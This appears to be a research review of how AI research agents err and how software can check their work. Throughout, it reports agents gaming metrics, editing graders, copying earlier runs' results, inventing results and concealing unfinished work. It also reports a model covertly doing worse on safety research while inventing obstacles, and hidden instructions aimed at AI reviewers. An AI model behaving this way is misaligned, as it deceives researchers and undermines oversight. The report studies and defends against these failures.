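Measured rates of gaming range from about 1 percent to well over half, largely because the studies gave agents different opportunities to game and counted different things. Prasad and colleagues hid shortcuts in the data. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) let agents edit the program that calculated their score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a rate from DeltaML-Bench, in which agents try to improve on published baselines in 48 research projects. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted how often papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the questions about cheating.

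| Source | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | The final program exploits the shortcut | 57.1% of runs |
| Atinafu and Cohen | Any edit to the grading program | 50% of runs |
| *Identical Runs, Different Results*, on DeltaML-Bench | Specification gaming | Up to 47.9% for one family of agents |
| Fei and colleagues | Fitting to the grader, leaking test data or picking favourable results | 10.1% of runs |
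| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Fixed values presented as computed results | 1% of checks |

The highest figure comes from seven agents that each attempted 180 tasks. Their rates ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate in the remaining runs was 46.8 percent.

The rate of gaming also depended on the shortcut. Agents exploited the repeated sources in 82.5 percent of runs. In another task, where the training data contained near-copies of the test rows, agents exploited them in 72.5 percent of runs. In the third, the labels were random, so no honest method could reliably score above 50 percent. Only 16.3 percent of those runs counted as gaming.

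The agent may have been innocent in some of these runs, because the judges also had to count programs that picked up the shortcut through ordinary optimisation. For example, a standard method that predicts each row from the most similar training rows would exploit near-copies even if the agent had never noticed them. But the 16.3 percent also leaves out a lot of rule-breaking. Agents often used the forbidden test labels to compare candidate models, and the judges did not count this if the final program was clean and its score on the hidden data was close to chance.

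The 50 percent rate that Atinafu and Cohen measured is weak evidence about leading agents, because they tested only TinyLlama, a very small model, and a version of Qwen. They also counted every edit to the grading program, whatever its purpose. Half the runs used one agent design and half used another, so a rate of exactly 50 percent could mean that one design always edited the grading program and the other never did. None of these agents tried to read the test data during training.

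Most tasks in the audit by Fei and colleagues had no explicit target, and the counts ranged from 2 of 100 runs for GPT-5 mini to 17 of 100 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Many of the problems in *Into the Unknown* also lacked a single number to improve, which may help explain its low rate of gaming. Checks comparing paper and code failed 52 percent of the time, but checks for fixed values and for use of outside code each failed only 1 percent of the time. Agents seem to game a score mainly when they have one and can easily raise it.

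Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) describe incidents of gaming in *ResearchGym* but give no overall rate. They removed the new method from the code of five 2025 conference papers and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. In one run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 could not generate the data it needed. It searched the computer, found the folders of five earlier runs and copied their precomputed results.

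In another run, the same agent built a system to match pictures with captions. One version found the right caption for 79.0 percent of pictures but the right picture for only 0.1 percent of captions. A second version found the right picture for 79.26 percent of captions but the right caption for only 0.1 percent of pictures. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of a single method, although no version achieved both. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected the result.

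### Hidden test sets

A hidden test set exposes shortcuts that stop working on new data. In the two BaitBench tasks that required a numerical prediction, the typical error of gaming runs was about 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public data, compared with 0.01 for the other runs. The judges could see these figures, so the difference does not independently confirm their verdicts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* also cites SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming tasks, where the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the task.

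But the README agent was also graded on new inputs, and its formula fitted them perfectly. A hidden test helps only if the shortcut fails on it. Prasad and colleagues could ensure this because they had planted the shortcuts themselves, but in ordinary research nobody has a list of the shortcuts an agent might find.

A hidden test also loses its value if the agent can consult it repeatedly. In one run, GLM-5.2 trained programs to detect attacks on computer networks. It then wrote a script that sent different decision thresholds to the grader and kept those with the highest accuracy. The log records 128 calls to the grader. The agent never saw the answers, but it still fitted its thresholds to them. The judge accepted the run as valid.

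Some forbidden methods also produce real improvements. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, programs that broke the data rules ranked highest, although no run had seen the hidden test data. Some programs had trained on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, and others had calculated features from the whole batch of cases they were supposed to predict. Someone has to read the code to find such violations, because the hidden score doesn't show them.

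### Explicit prohibitions

In half of the BaitBench runs, the instructions warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. The average rate of gaming fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent, though this could be chance. Gaming in the warned runs is stronger evidence of rule-breaking, because the agents were explicitly warned.

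Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not reduce gaming either. It occurred in 56.3 percent of runs with this instruction and 55.6 percent without it.

Bans on particular actions might work better than general warnings. In a pilot study, Prasad and colleagues had agents train a small language model to do well on a benchmark. The original instructions banned specific tricks, such as training on the test data or editing the evaluation program, and none of the four runs cheated. When the researchers removed these bans, four of five runs cheated. The runs also differed in length and in the model being trained, so this is weak evidence.

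In another pilot comparison, two of three runs cheated under the looser instructions, but none of three did when the agent also had to log its experiments. But such small samples can be misleading. All the agents in the main study had to keep a log, and most still gamed the score.

### Graders that the agent cannot reach

Atinafu and Cohen tested technical barriers with scripted attacks that always tried both to alter the grader and to read the test data. Without protection, both attacks succeeded every time. When they calculated the score with a separate copy of the grader, altering the original had no effect, but reading the test data still worked. When they blocked only access to the test data, altering the grader still worked. The two barriers together stopped every attack.

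With ordinary agents, no edit to the grader affected the score once the researchers used the separate copy. This protection increased the median running time by 25 to 31 percent, and it does not make an agent less inclined to edit the grader.

The agent must also have no access to other people's results. After discovering the copying, Garikaparthi and colleagues isolated each run from the files of earlier ones. They also built an inspection agent that searches logs and file changes after a run for signs of tampering, and tested it by planting known tricks.

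Barriers of this kind do not stop an agent from exploiting the task itself. The BaitBench grader was already read-only, and agents still gamed more than half of the runs. The README agent and the quantum agent did not need to touch the grader either. Fei and colleagues argue that adding another score would only create another target, and that someone outside the run has to check whether the method supports the conclusion. To check the README and quantum agents' programs, that person could simply change the equation, or the kind of errors the quantum code has to correct, and run the program again. A program that really learned or searched could adapt its answer, but these two would return the same answer as before.

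## Do the errors shrink as models get stronger?

Some errors do shrink. The newest agents invent fewer sources and results than weaker ones, and their papers describe the agents' own work far more accurately. They still often miss the scientific goal, and it is unclear whether they draw more careful conclusions. OpenAI has found a fault in one of its newest models that the previous model barely had.

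A model can be stronger because it is larger, with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or because it belongs to a newer generation, which usually differs in both training methods and size. The same model can also do better when it gets more time or computation for each run. Most of the evidence compares generations, and developers seldom disclose everything they changed between them, so it is rarely clear why a newer model has a lower error rate.

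### Lack of ability or bad habits?

Many errors may come from a lack of knowledge or skill, and stronger models would make fewer of these. An agent that knows more physics is more likely to notice a wrong unit, and one that keeps track of longer texts is less likely to forget the settings in its plan. Better programming skills could also prevent some false reports, because the agent in MLR-Bench typically made up results after a program had failed. Developers can also train each new model to avoid the faults that auditors found in the last one.

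Many of these errors may persist in stronger models because avoiding them requires no ability that current agents lack. Fei and colleagues point out that the same agent writes the report and the files that contradict it, so it could compare the two. In the most frequent pattern they found, the agent had already identified the flaw. They therefore predicted that stronger models were unlikely to eliminate unsupported claims, because agents are not required to check the report against the files.

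*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training rewards the appearance of finished work, which may encourage overclaiming. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to a gap may score lower than one that claims to have done everything. A more capable model could then learn to make its claims more convincing instead of more accurate. The paper does not test this explanation.

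### Eight models on the same tasks

The audit by Fei and colleagues supports each view for some errors. The table shows in how many of each model's 100 runs the judge found each pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 has its own column because it had the fewest faults overall.

| Pattern | Lowest model | Highest model | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 3 | 36 | 3 |
| Invented or untraceable sources | 13 | 61 | 17 |
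| Citations or methods made up during writing | 14 | 66 | 14 |
| Superficial review of its own work | 18 | 60 | 18 |
| Claims with no trace in code or logs | 46 | 77 | 49 |
| Code differs from the reported method | 54 | 87 | 63 |
| Conclusion does not follow from the method | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Exaggeration or concealed failures | 69 | 88 | 86 |
| Serious flaw found but not fixed | 60 | 92 | 84 |

The best model invented far less evidence than the worst but made nearly as many unsupported claims. The first three rows of the table, which Fei and colleagues call invented evidence, total 34 instances for Claude Opus 4.8 and 133 for GPT-5 mini, almost four times as many. Unsupported claims cover five patterns, including the table's rows on untraceable claims, mismatched code and conclusions that do not follow. Their totals range only from 288 for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 to 350 for Qwen3.7-Max.

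The software around the models cannot explain the whole difference in how often they invented results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max both ran in Claude Code, yet Opus had the fewest invented results and Qwen had the most. Opus left output files missing or broken in 8 runs, compared with 54 for Qwen. Fei and colleagues attribute such delivery failures to how a system is built, but in this comparison the model clearly mattered too.

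Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its work more thoroughly than GPT-5 mini but was barely better at correcting serious flaws. Its reviews were superficial in 18 runs, compared with 60 for GPT-5 mini, but it left serious flaws uncorrected in 84 runs, compared with 87. Gemini 3.5 Flash left serious flaws uncorrected in the fewest runs, 60, but this may be because it found fewer of them, as its reviews were superficial in 54 runs.

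The rates may be less flat than they look, for two reasons. The judge had a quota of problems to find, so it kept searching in good runs as well as bad ones, which would make models look more alike. The rates are also imprecise, since a rate of 78 percent in 100 runs has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. But neither the quota nor chance easily explains why Claude Opus 4.8 exaggerated its findings more often than six of the other seven models.

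### Nine agents on open problems

*Into the Unknown*, which included newer models, provides the strongest evidence for improvement. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed the integrity check and how many had each fault.

| Model | Passed integrity | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work | Scientific targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
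| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

None of GPT-6 Astra's papers disagreed with their code or contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. One paper falsely claimed that work had been completed, and one used held-out test data during development. These faults explain at most two of its four integrity failures, so the judge must have failed at least two papers for reasons outside the published categories.

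The strict scoring rule makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. Each paper faced about 18 integrity questions, and one failure was enough to fail the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65 percent of these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90 percent and GPT-6 Astra passed 98 percent. If the answers to different questions were independent, the chance of passing all 18 would be:

- Claude Opus 4.8: 0.65¹⁸, or less than 0.1 percent
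- Claude Opus 5.5: 0.90¹⁸, or about 15 percent
- GPT-6 Astra: 0.98¹⁸, or about 70 percent

These estimates are close to the actual results of 0, 27 and 73 percent. The difference in individual errors is still large, with Opus 4.8 failing about one question in three and GPT-6 Astra about one in 45.

Scientific success improved much less. GPT-6 Astra missed the scientists' targets in 9 papers, as many as Claude Opus 4.8. But fewer of its papers had an inadequate analysis or explanation, 8 compared with 13 for Opus 4.8. Some targets may have been out of reach, because nobody had solved the problems before. A missed target isn't an integrity fault if the paper admits it, and on these tasks the newest agents often failed at the science but reported the failure accurately.

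### How far this overturns the prediction

Fei and colleagues had found unsupported claims at similar rates in all eight systems they tested, but those systems included none of the three models that passed any integrity checks. The two audits agree on the models they both tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which often made unsupported claims in Fei and colleagues' audit and failed all 15 integrity checks in the other.

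The results for GPT-6 Astra therefore contradict the part of the prediction about false descriptions of an agent's own work. A new model can nearly eliminate them, at least when it is given the rules. Every agent in *Into the Unknown* was told in advance that its numbers had to trace back to the logs, and had to assess its own submission whenever the harness restarted it. This is close to the requirement that Fei and colleagues said was missing. But it was not enough by itself, because six of the nine agents received the same rules and failed every time.

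Results from three Claude models, all run in the same harness, also suggest that integrity does not simply follow from scientific ability. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of scientific and completeness questions passed rose from 60 to 67 percent, while the share of integrity questions passed fell from 65 to 60 percent. Opus 5.5 then passed 80 percent of the scientific and completeness questions and 90 percent of the integrity questions. A change in training may explain this later jump, which would fit the pessimist's diagnosis but not the conclusion that newer models won't help.

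The prediction could still hold for conclusions that go too far. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found no misleading comparisons or conclusions in papers by the three best agents, but it answered a fixed list of questions and rarely found this fault in any agent's work. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, however, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of a published technique without acknowledging it. The most useful experiment would be to run GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100 tasks that Fei and colleagues used, with no added rules of conduct.

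### GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers

*Into the Unknown* also used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, which is a reason to distrust the model's high score. Earlier research found that language models can recognise and prefer their own text. Even without this preference, a judge may miss the same errors as an agent that runs on the same model.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the papers, three or four from each agent, with the same instructions and questions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers on integrity, compared with six for GPT-6 Astra. It passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

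Both judges ranked the developers in the same order. GPT-6 Astra failed OpenAI's agents on 3.5 percent of the integrity questions, Anthropic's on 16.7 percent and the open-weight models (those anyone can download) on 27.6 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 failed them on 1.3, 8.1 and 23.9 percent. If GPT-6 Astra had been overlooking faults in OpenAI's papers, Claude Opus 5.5, which comes from a rival company, should have found more of them, but it found fewer.

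Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference between developers was not statistically significant. Claude judges may also be more lenient in general. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges graded identical answers from 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1 percent on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2 percent. This gap of about 7 points was much larger than the 1.8-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6. Comparing two generations of models can therefore mislead if a different judge graded each one.

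The re-grading makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's lead, but the size of the lead is still uncertain. Only eight of the 30 papers came from OpenAI's agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded most papers just once. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, and no human expert decided which was right. The agents' software also differed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the program for checking whether a run was complete failed to start much more often for some Claude-based agents than for others.

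The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number checker could trace only 14 percent of the numbers in Opus's papers to a source, compared with 63 percent for Sol. Only two or three of the judge's questions per paper were about where numbers came from, so they mostly covered headline results. Claude Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and be less careful with the rest.

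The evidence for this is limited. Nearly all of the agent's numbers appeared somewhere in its files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 untraced claims by hand, they found some genuine results in sentences crowded with numbers, and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. They call their explanation a hypothesis. The checker's high result for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four papers.

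### Do longer runs help?

In *Into the Unknown*, the agents that ran longest did not write the best papers. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours per paper, GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 took 5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 19.5 hours and never passed the integrity check.

*Into the Unknown* measures the relationship with Somers' D, which compares runs in pairs:

D = (pairs where the longer run scored higher − pairs where it scored lower) / all pairs with different run times

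Suppose three agents work on the same problem for 2, 5 and 10 hours and pass 90, 60 and 70 percent of the questions. The longer run scored higher in one of the three pairs (10 hours against 5) and lower in the other two, so D is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33. D would be 1 if the longer run always scored higher and −1 if it always scored lower.

For runs by different agents on the same problem, D averaged −0.31 for integrity and −0.32 for the other questions. If there are no ties, a D of −0.31 means the longer run scored lower in about two thirds of pairs. This doesn't show that extra time did any harm, because the weakest agents were also the slowest.

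D was −0.02 for integrity (95 percent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and −0.06 for the other questions when comparing runs by the same agent on different problems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reached the same result with a regression. Longer runs had lower integrity scores overall, but the association disappeared once they accounted for the agent and the problem.

Neither analysis tests what would happen if an agent had more time. The agents had no time limit and decided when to stop, and a harder problem may both take longer and produce a worse paper. A proper test would give the same agent different amounts of time for the same problem. Onweller and colleagues ran a similar test by varying how many tool calls a model could make, and more calls led to worse citations. Extra time also can't help an agent that doesn't use it, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied left more than half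 of their budget unused.

### Do larger models help?

Larger models seem to do more of the work, but their reports are not clearly more honest about what they left out. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing program. All the files fitted within each model's input limit. A program then checked from the logs whether the agent had read at least one distinctive line from every file.

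The test included three sizes of GPT-5.6: Luna, Terra and Sol. Sol, the strongest, read from every file in 41 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent for Luna and 18 percent for Terra. In runs where they missed a file, the models usually claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Sol did this in 95 percent of such runs, Luna in 96 percent and Terra in 90 percent. Sol's reports misled the user in 56 percent of all runs, compared with about 75 percent for the other two, but only because Sol read from every file more often.

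GLM-5.3 and its lighter Flash version were even more alike. Each read from every file in 40 percent of runs. In the remaining runs, their reports were misleading 65 and 67 percent of the time. For the three Claude models, that rate ranged from 59 to 83 percent. In another 1,200 runs with Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often a report of an incomplete review was misleading.

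According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had already tried to train this fault out of an earlier model by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Still, 94 percent of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

Yet the same GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of 15 integrity checks in *Into the Unknown*, where the tasks and instructions were very different. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to say how they had chosen what to review, but did not give them a detailed code of conduct. A model's honesty in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its honesty in another.

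Model size matters more for errors in reading and in noticing problems. Hirsch and colleagues compared two systems that summarised documents one at a time. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, made mistakes in 14.9 percent of its output, and the other system in 0.9 percent. They attribute the gap to the models because the summarising step was otherwise the same. In *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write code for graphics chips, Claude Fable 5.2 ignored or overlooked about 5 percent of performance errors, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored most of them. Fable 5.2 is also newer, which could explain some or all of the difference.

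### Guessing and covertly worse work

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models factual questions and dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines the other 20 has a rate of 20 out of 40, or 50 percent.

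Artificial Analysis's November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gave a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. All four models are recent, so guessing doesn't disappear automatically as models improve. It seems to depend on how a developer trains its models.

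A model that often guesses doesn't necessarily write dishonest papers. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, yet it was among the three best agents in *Into the Unknown*. Research agents can look facts up, and the integrity check compares a paper with the agent's files, not with general knowledge. Guessing is more dangerous when an agent supplies a fact from memory, such as a trial registration number or the normal range of a measurement.

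OpenAI found a more unusual fault in GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best integrity score. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reports that staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks, framed as research to make AI either safer or more capable. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items in the capability version and about 10 percent in the safety version, where it didn't say that it was doing worse work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

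The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The checks that GPT-6 Astra did well on could also miss such a fault. If an agent makes a half-hearted attempt, gets a poor result and reports it accurately, the paper will match the code and every number will match the files. An auditor who sees only this run cannot tell that the agent could have done better. OpenAI detected the gap by comparing performance on matched tasks, which an ordinary research project doesn't have.

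### Falling, flat and new errors

The table sorts the main errors by how they change as models get stronger.

| Trend | Error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Invented sources and results | Fairly strong for differences between models, because eight models did the same tasks; weaker for change over time |
| Falling | Reports that contradict the agent's own code or results | Moderate: the drop is large and two judges rank the developers alike, but it comes from 15 problems with explicit rules |
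| Flat | Flaws found but not fixed, and conclusions that are too strong | Moderate for the eight models in the larger audit; weak for newer ones |
| Flat | Failure to disclose unfinished work | Moderate: over a thousand runs with models of several sizes, but only on file reviews |
| Flat | Missed scientific targets | Weak: 15 papers per agent, on problems that may be too hard |
| New | Covertly worse work on some tasks | Good for one model, which its own developer tested; unknown for others |

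Other errors show no clear trend. In the audit by Fei and colleagues, visible execution faults ranged from 8 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 44 for Qwen3.7-Max. But each model mistook bugs or noise for findings in 45 to 64 runs, and Opus 4.8 was no better than average. It also left out important baselines or ablations in 47 runs, close to the overall rate. Stronger models may be better at fixing faults that produce an error message than at noticing those that don't. For metric gaming, the studies can't establish a trend because they differ too much in what they counted and how easy they made it to cheat.

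A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer errors, because stronger agents attempt more. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the reasoning of coding agents running on older and newer DeepSeek and Qwen models. The newer models solved considerably more tasks, but they also reasoned at greater length and made more false claims, 60 percent more for DeepSeek and 130 percent more for Qwen. The study suggests that the newer models may have been working through harder questions. Many of these claims never reach the final answer, but anyone who checks a newer model's reasoning will have more mistakes to find.

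## Can software check an agent's research?

Software can find many of the errors in an agent's research, and it usually finds more when it has access to more of the work. The table shows what a checker could learn about the bird-song study at four levels of access.

| The checker has | It can find out | It cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The abstract and a table give different accuracies | Whether any experiment ran |
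| The text, code and logs | Clips from one site are in both the training and the test set | How much this inflated the accuracy |
| A rerun of the code | The improvement disappears when each site is in only one set | Whether the test suits the ecologist's question |
| A formal proof | The splitting function can never put one site in both sets | Whether artificial noise helps to recognise birds |

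### The text alone

Software can read a paper's text with little effort, and conferences already use it to do so. According to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, the AI conference AAAI-26 added an AI review for 22,977 papers.

A text-only checker does best on mistakes that are visible on the page. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looks only for errors with a clear right or wrong answer, such as incorrect formulas or claims that contradict the reported results. Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in published papers, a precision of 83 percent. Precision does not measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

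An earlier test gave much worse results. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), models had to find known errors in published papers. The best model found 21.1 percent of the known errors, and 6.1 percent of the errors it reported were known ones. Its true precision may be higher, because some of its other reports may have described real errors that nobody had recorded. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors. Both tests used models from 2025.

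An author who wants to deceive a reviewer that reads only the paper's text has a large advantage. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes convincing papers without running any experiments, and submitted the papers to a panel of reviewers based on several language models. The reviewers accepted up to 18 percent of the fabricated papers, depending on the conditions.

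The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. A conference could hold back any paper with an unresolved concern, but this would work only if the concerns were reliable, and the reviewers were barely better than chance at detecting fabrication. The countermeasures that Jiang and colleagues tried helped only slightly.

Authors can also manipulate the reviewer directly. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) mentions cases where researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in the figures of published papers.

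### A journal run by agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, the study of 936 agents, compares several levels of access within one community. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led it. According to Maier, the study lasted twelve weeks and grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. Human operators provided hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

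The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, posted their papers to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Most of their experiments used small open-weight language models, so that others could check every result by running code.

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test, its text-only referees reviewed 16 flawed drafts and a corrected version of each. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts (69 percent) but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

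The referees therefore objected almost as often after the correction as before it. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the agent that edited the journal concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An author would gain nothing with such referees by admitting a weakness. All 21 text-only judge configurations in the study also failed a basic check that used papers whose words had been scrambled.

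### Adding the code and logs

When the referee panel stopped because its credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between code and claim in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

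Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent and the result was no longer statistically significant.

These cases are striking, but there are only a few of them. The controlled test by Luo and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the benefit. In that test, access to logs and code raised a model's accuracy from 51 to 74 percent. The next table splits this result by type of fault. "Found" is the share of faulty projects that the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects it flagged.

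| Fault | Found: paper only | Found: with logs and code | False alarms: paper only | False alarms: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Detection improves most for data leakage, because the code shows exactly how the agent divided the data. The logs matter more for detecting whether the agent selected results by test score, because they contain the runs it left out of the paper.

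These figures may be too favourable. Luo and colleagues told the model which fault to look for and gave it rules for recognising that fault. They also planted many of the cases of data leakage and metric misuse by hand, which may have made them easier to find. On the other hand, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now well behind the best models.

Half of the projects in the test had the fault. When a fault is rarer, a larger share of the warnings will be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have leaked data. With the logs and code, the model would find 83 of them and wrongly flag 22 percent of the other 900, or 198. Only 83 of its 281 warnings, or 30 percent, would be correct. With the paper alone, 47 of its 551 warnings, or 9 percent, would be correct, slightly worse than the 10 percent expected from picking papers at random.

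When OpenAI tested a model that reviews code, the model caught a large share of the known serious bugs even with little time, and extra time mostly reduced false alarms. With less time, however, its performance fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that people had already found, so it cannot show how well the model catches bugs that people overlook.

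### Gates that block unsupported claims

A checker can also work during the run. A gate is a piece of software that refuses to let a claim into the paper until the agent points to the evidence for it. In simplified form, a gate for the bird-song study might look like this:

```python
def may_report(claim, runs):
    run = runs.get(claim.run_id)
    return (run is not None
            and run.finished
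            and run.test_set == claim.test_set
            and round(run.accuracy, 1) == claim.accuracy)
```

Suppose the agent tries to report an accuracy of 84.0 percent at new sites. It has to name the run that produced this number. The gate rejects the claim if the run doesn't exist, crashed, or used recordings from the old sites. This last check would catch the misattribution in the earlier example.

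A gate has an advantage over an instruction because the agent can't ignore it. The agent in MLR-Bench used synthetic results despite instructions not to. But the simple gate above would not have stopped it either, because its substitute program ran to the end and produced numbers, so the run would count as finished. The gate would also have to check which data the program had read.

The gate also depends on accurate labels. If the agent itself labels each run with the recordings it used and makes a mistake, the gate will compare one wrong label with another and pass the claim. It is safer for the harness to log the files that the program opens. This gate also cannot check claims without numbers, such as "artificial noise makes the classifier robust".

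The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* kept a similar record, a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. According to Maier, agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. The ledger had no influence on the conclusions agents drew from the numbers, and they still often mistook a null result for proof that no effect existed.

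### Running the objection

Recomputing a number from saved output only shows whether the paper matches the files. A checker can find out whether a suspected fault matters by rerunning the experiment without it.

A guest editor at the *Journal of Agent Research* turned each of 276 criticisms from the referees into a script and ran it on the data that the agents had deposited. The headline conclusion no longer held for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, and for 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

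The referees' labels therefore had some value, since a major criticism was about two and a half times as likely as a minor one to overturn the conclusion. But half of the major criticisms did not affect the conclusion, and the referees had labelled as minor 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned one. An editor who acted only on the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of the fatal flaws and demanded changes to many papers whose conclusions were sound.

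This kind of test depends on experiments that are quick to run. The agents mostly studied small language models, so a script could settle a dispute quickly. Testing a criticism of a clinical trial or a month-long simulation would take far more than a script.

Software can now rerun existing code on a large scale. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language model to the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. The model tried to reproduce the original calculations and compared the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent) of the articles or their appendices. This figure is not an error rate, because a discrepancy can be trivial and may lie in the published files rather than in the article.

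A rerun also repeats any bug in the code, such as the faulty join in the four-site example. An independent reimplementation might catch it. The workflow by Schwartz and colleagues also rewrites calculations, but does so to improve them. In 496 articles, the new version was more than ten times faster than the original and about as accurate or better.

### Formal proof

Mathematics allows a stricter check. In a language such as Lean, the author writes out a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can verify every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

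Ordinary mathematical papers, including those by strong models, come with no such assurance. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints by an internal model on open mathematical problems. It withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

But a proof checker cannot tell whether the formal theorem is the one that the author meant. Lean accepts this example:

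```lean
theorem new_result (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 < 0) : x = 7 :=
  absurd h (not_lt.mpr (sq_nonneg x))
```

The theorem that every real number with a negative square equals 7 has a correct proof, but it is useless because no real number has a negative square. An agent could make the same mistake in a long list of conditions that nothing can satisfy all at once, and then present the empty result as a breakthrough with a valid proof.

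Real cases are harder to spot. Torres reports a gap between the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the version the company had formalised in Lean. The proof checker could not detect this gap because it checks only the Lean version. A mathematician must compare the two, but only has to check the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

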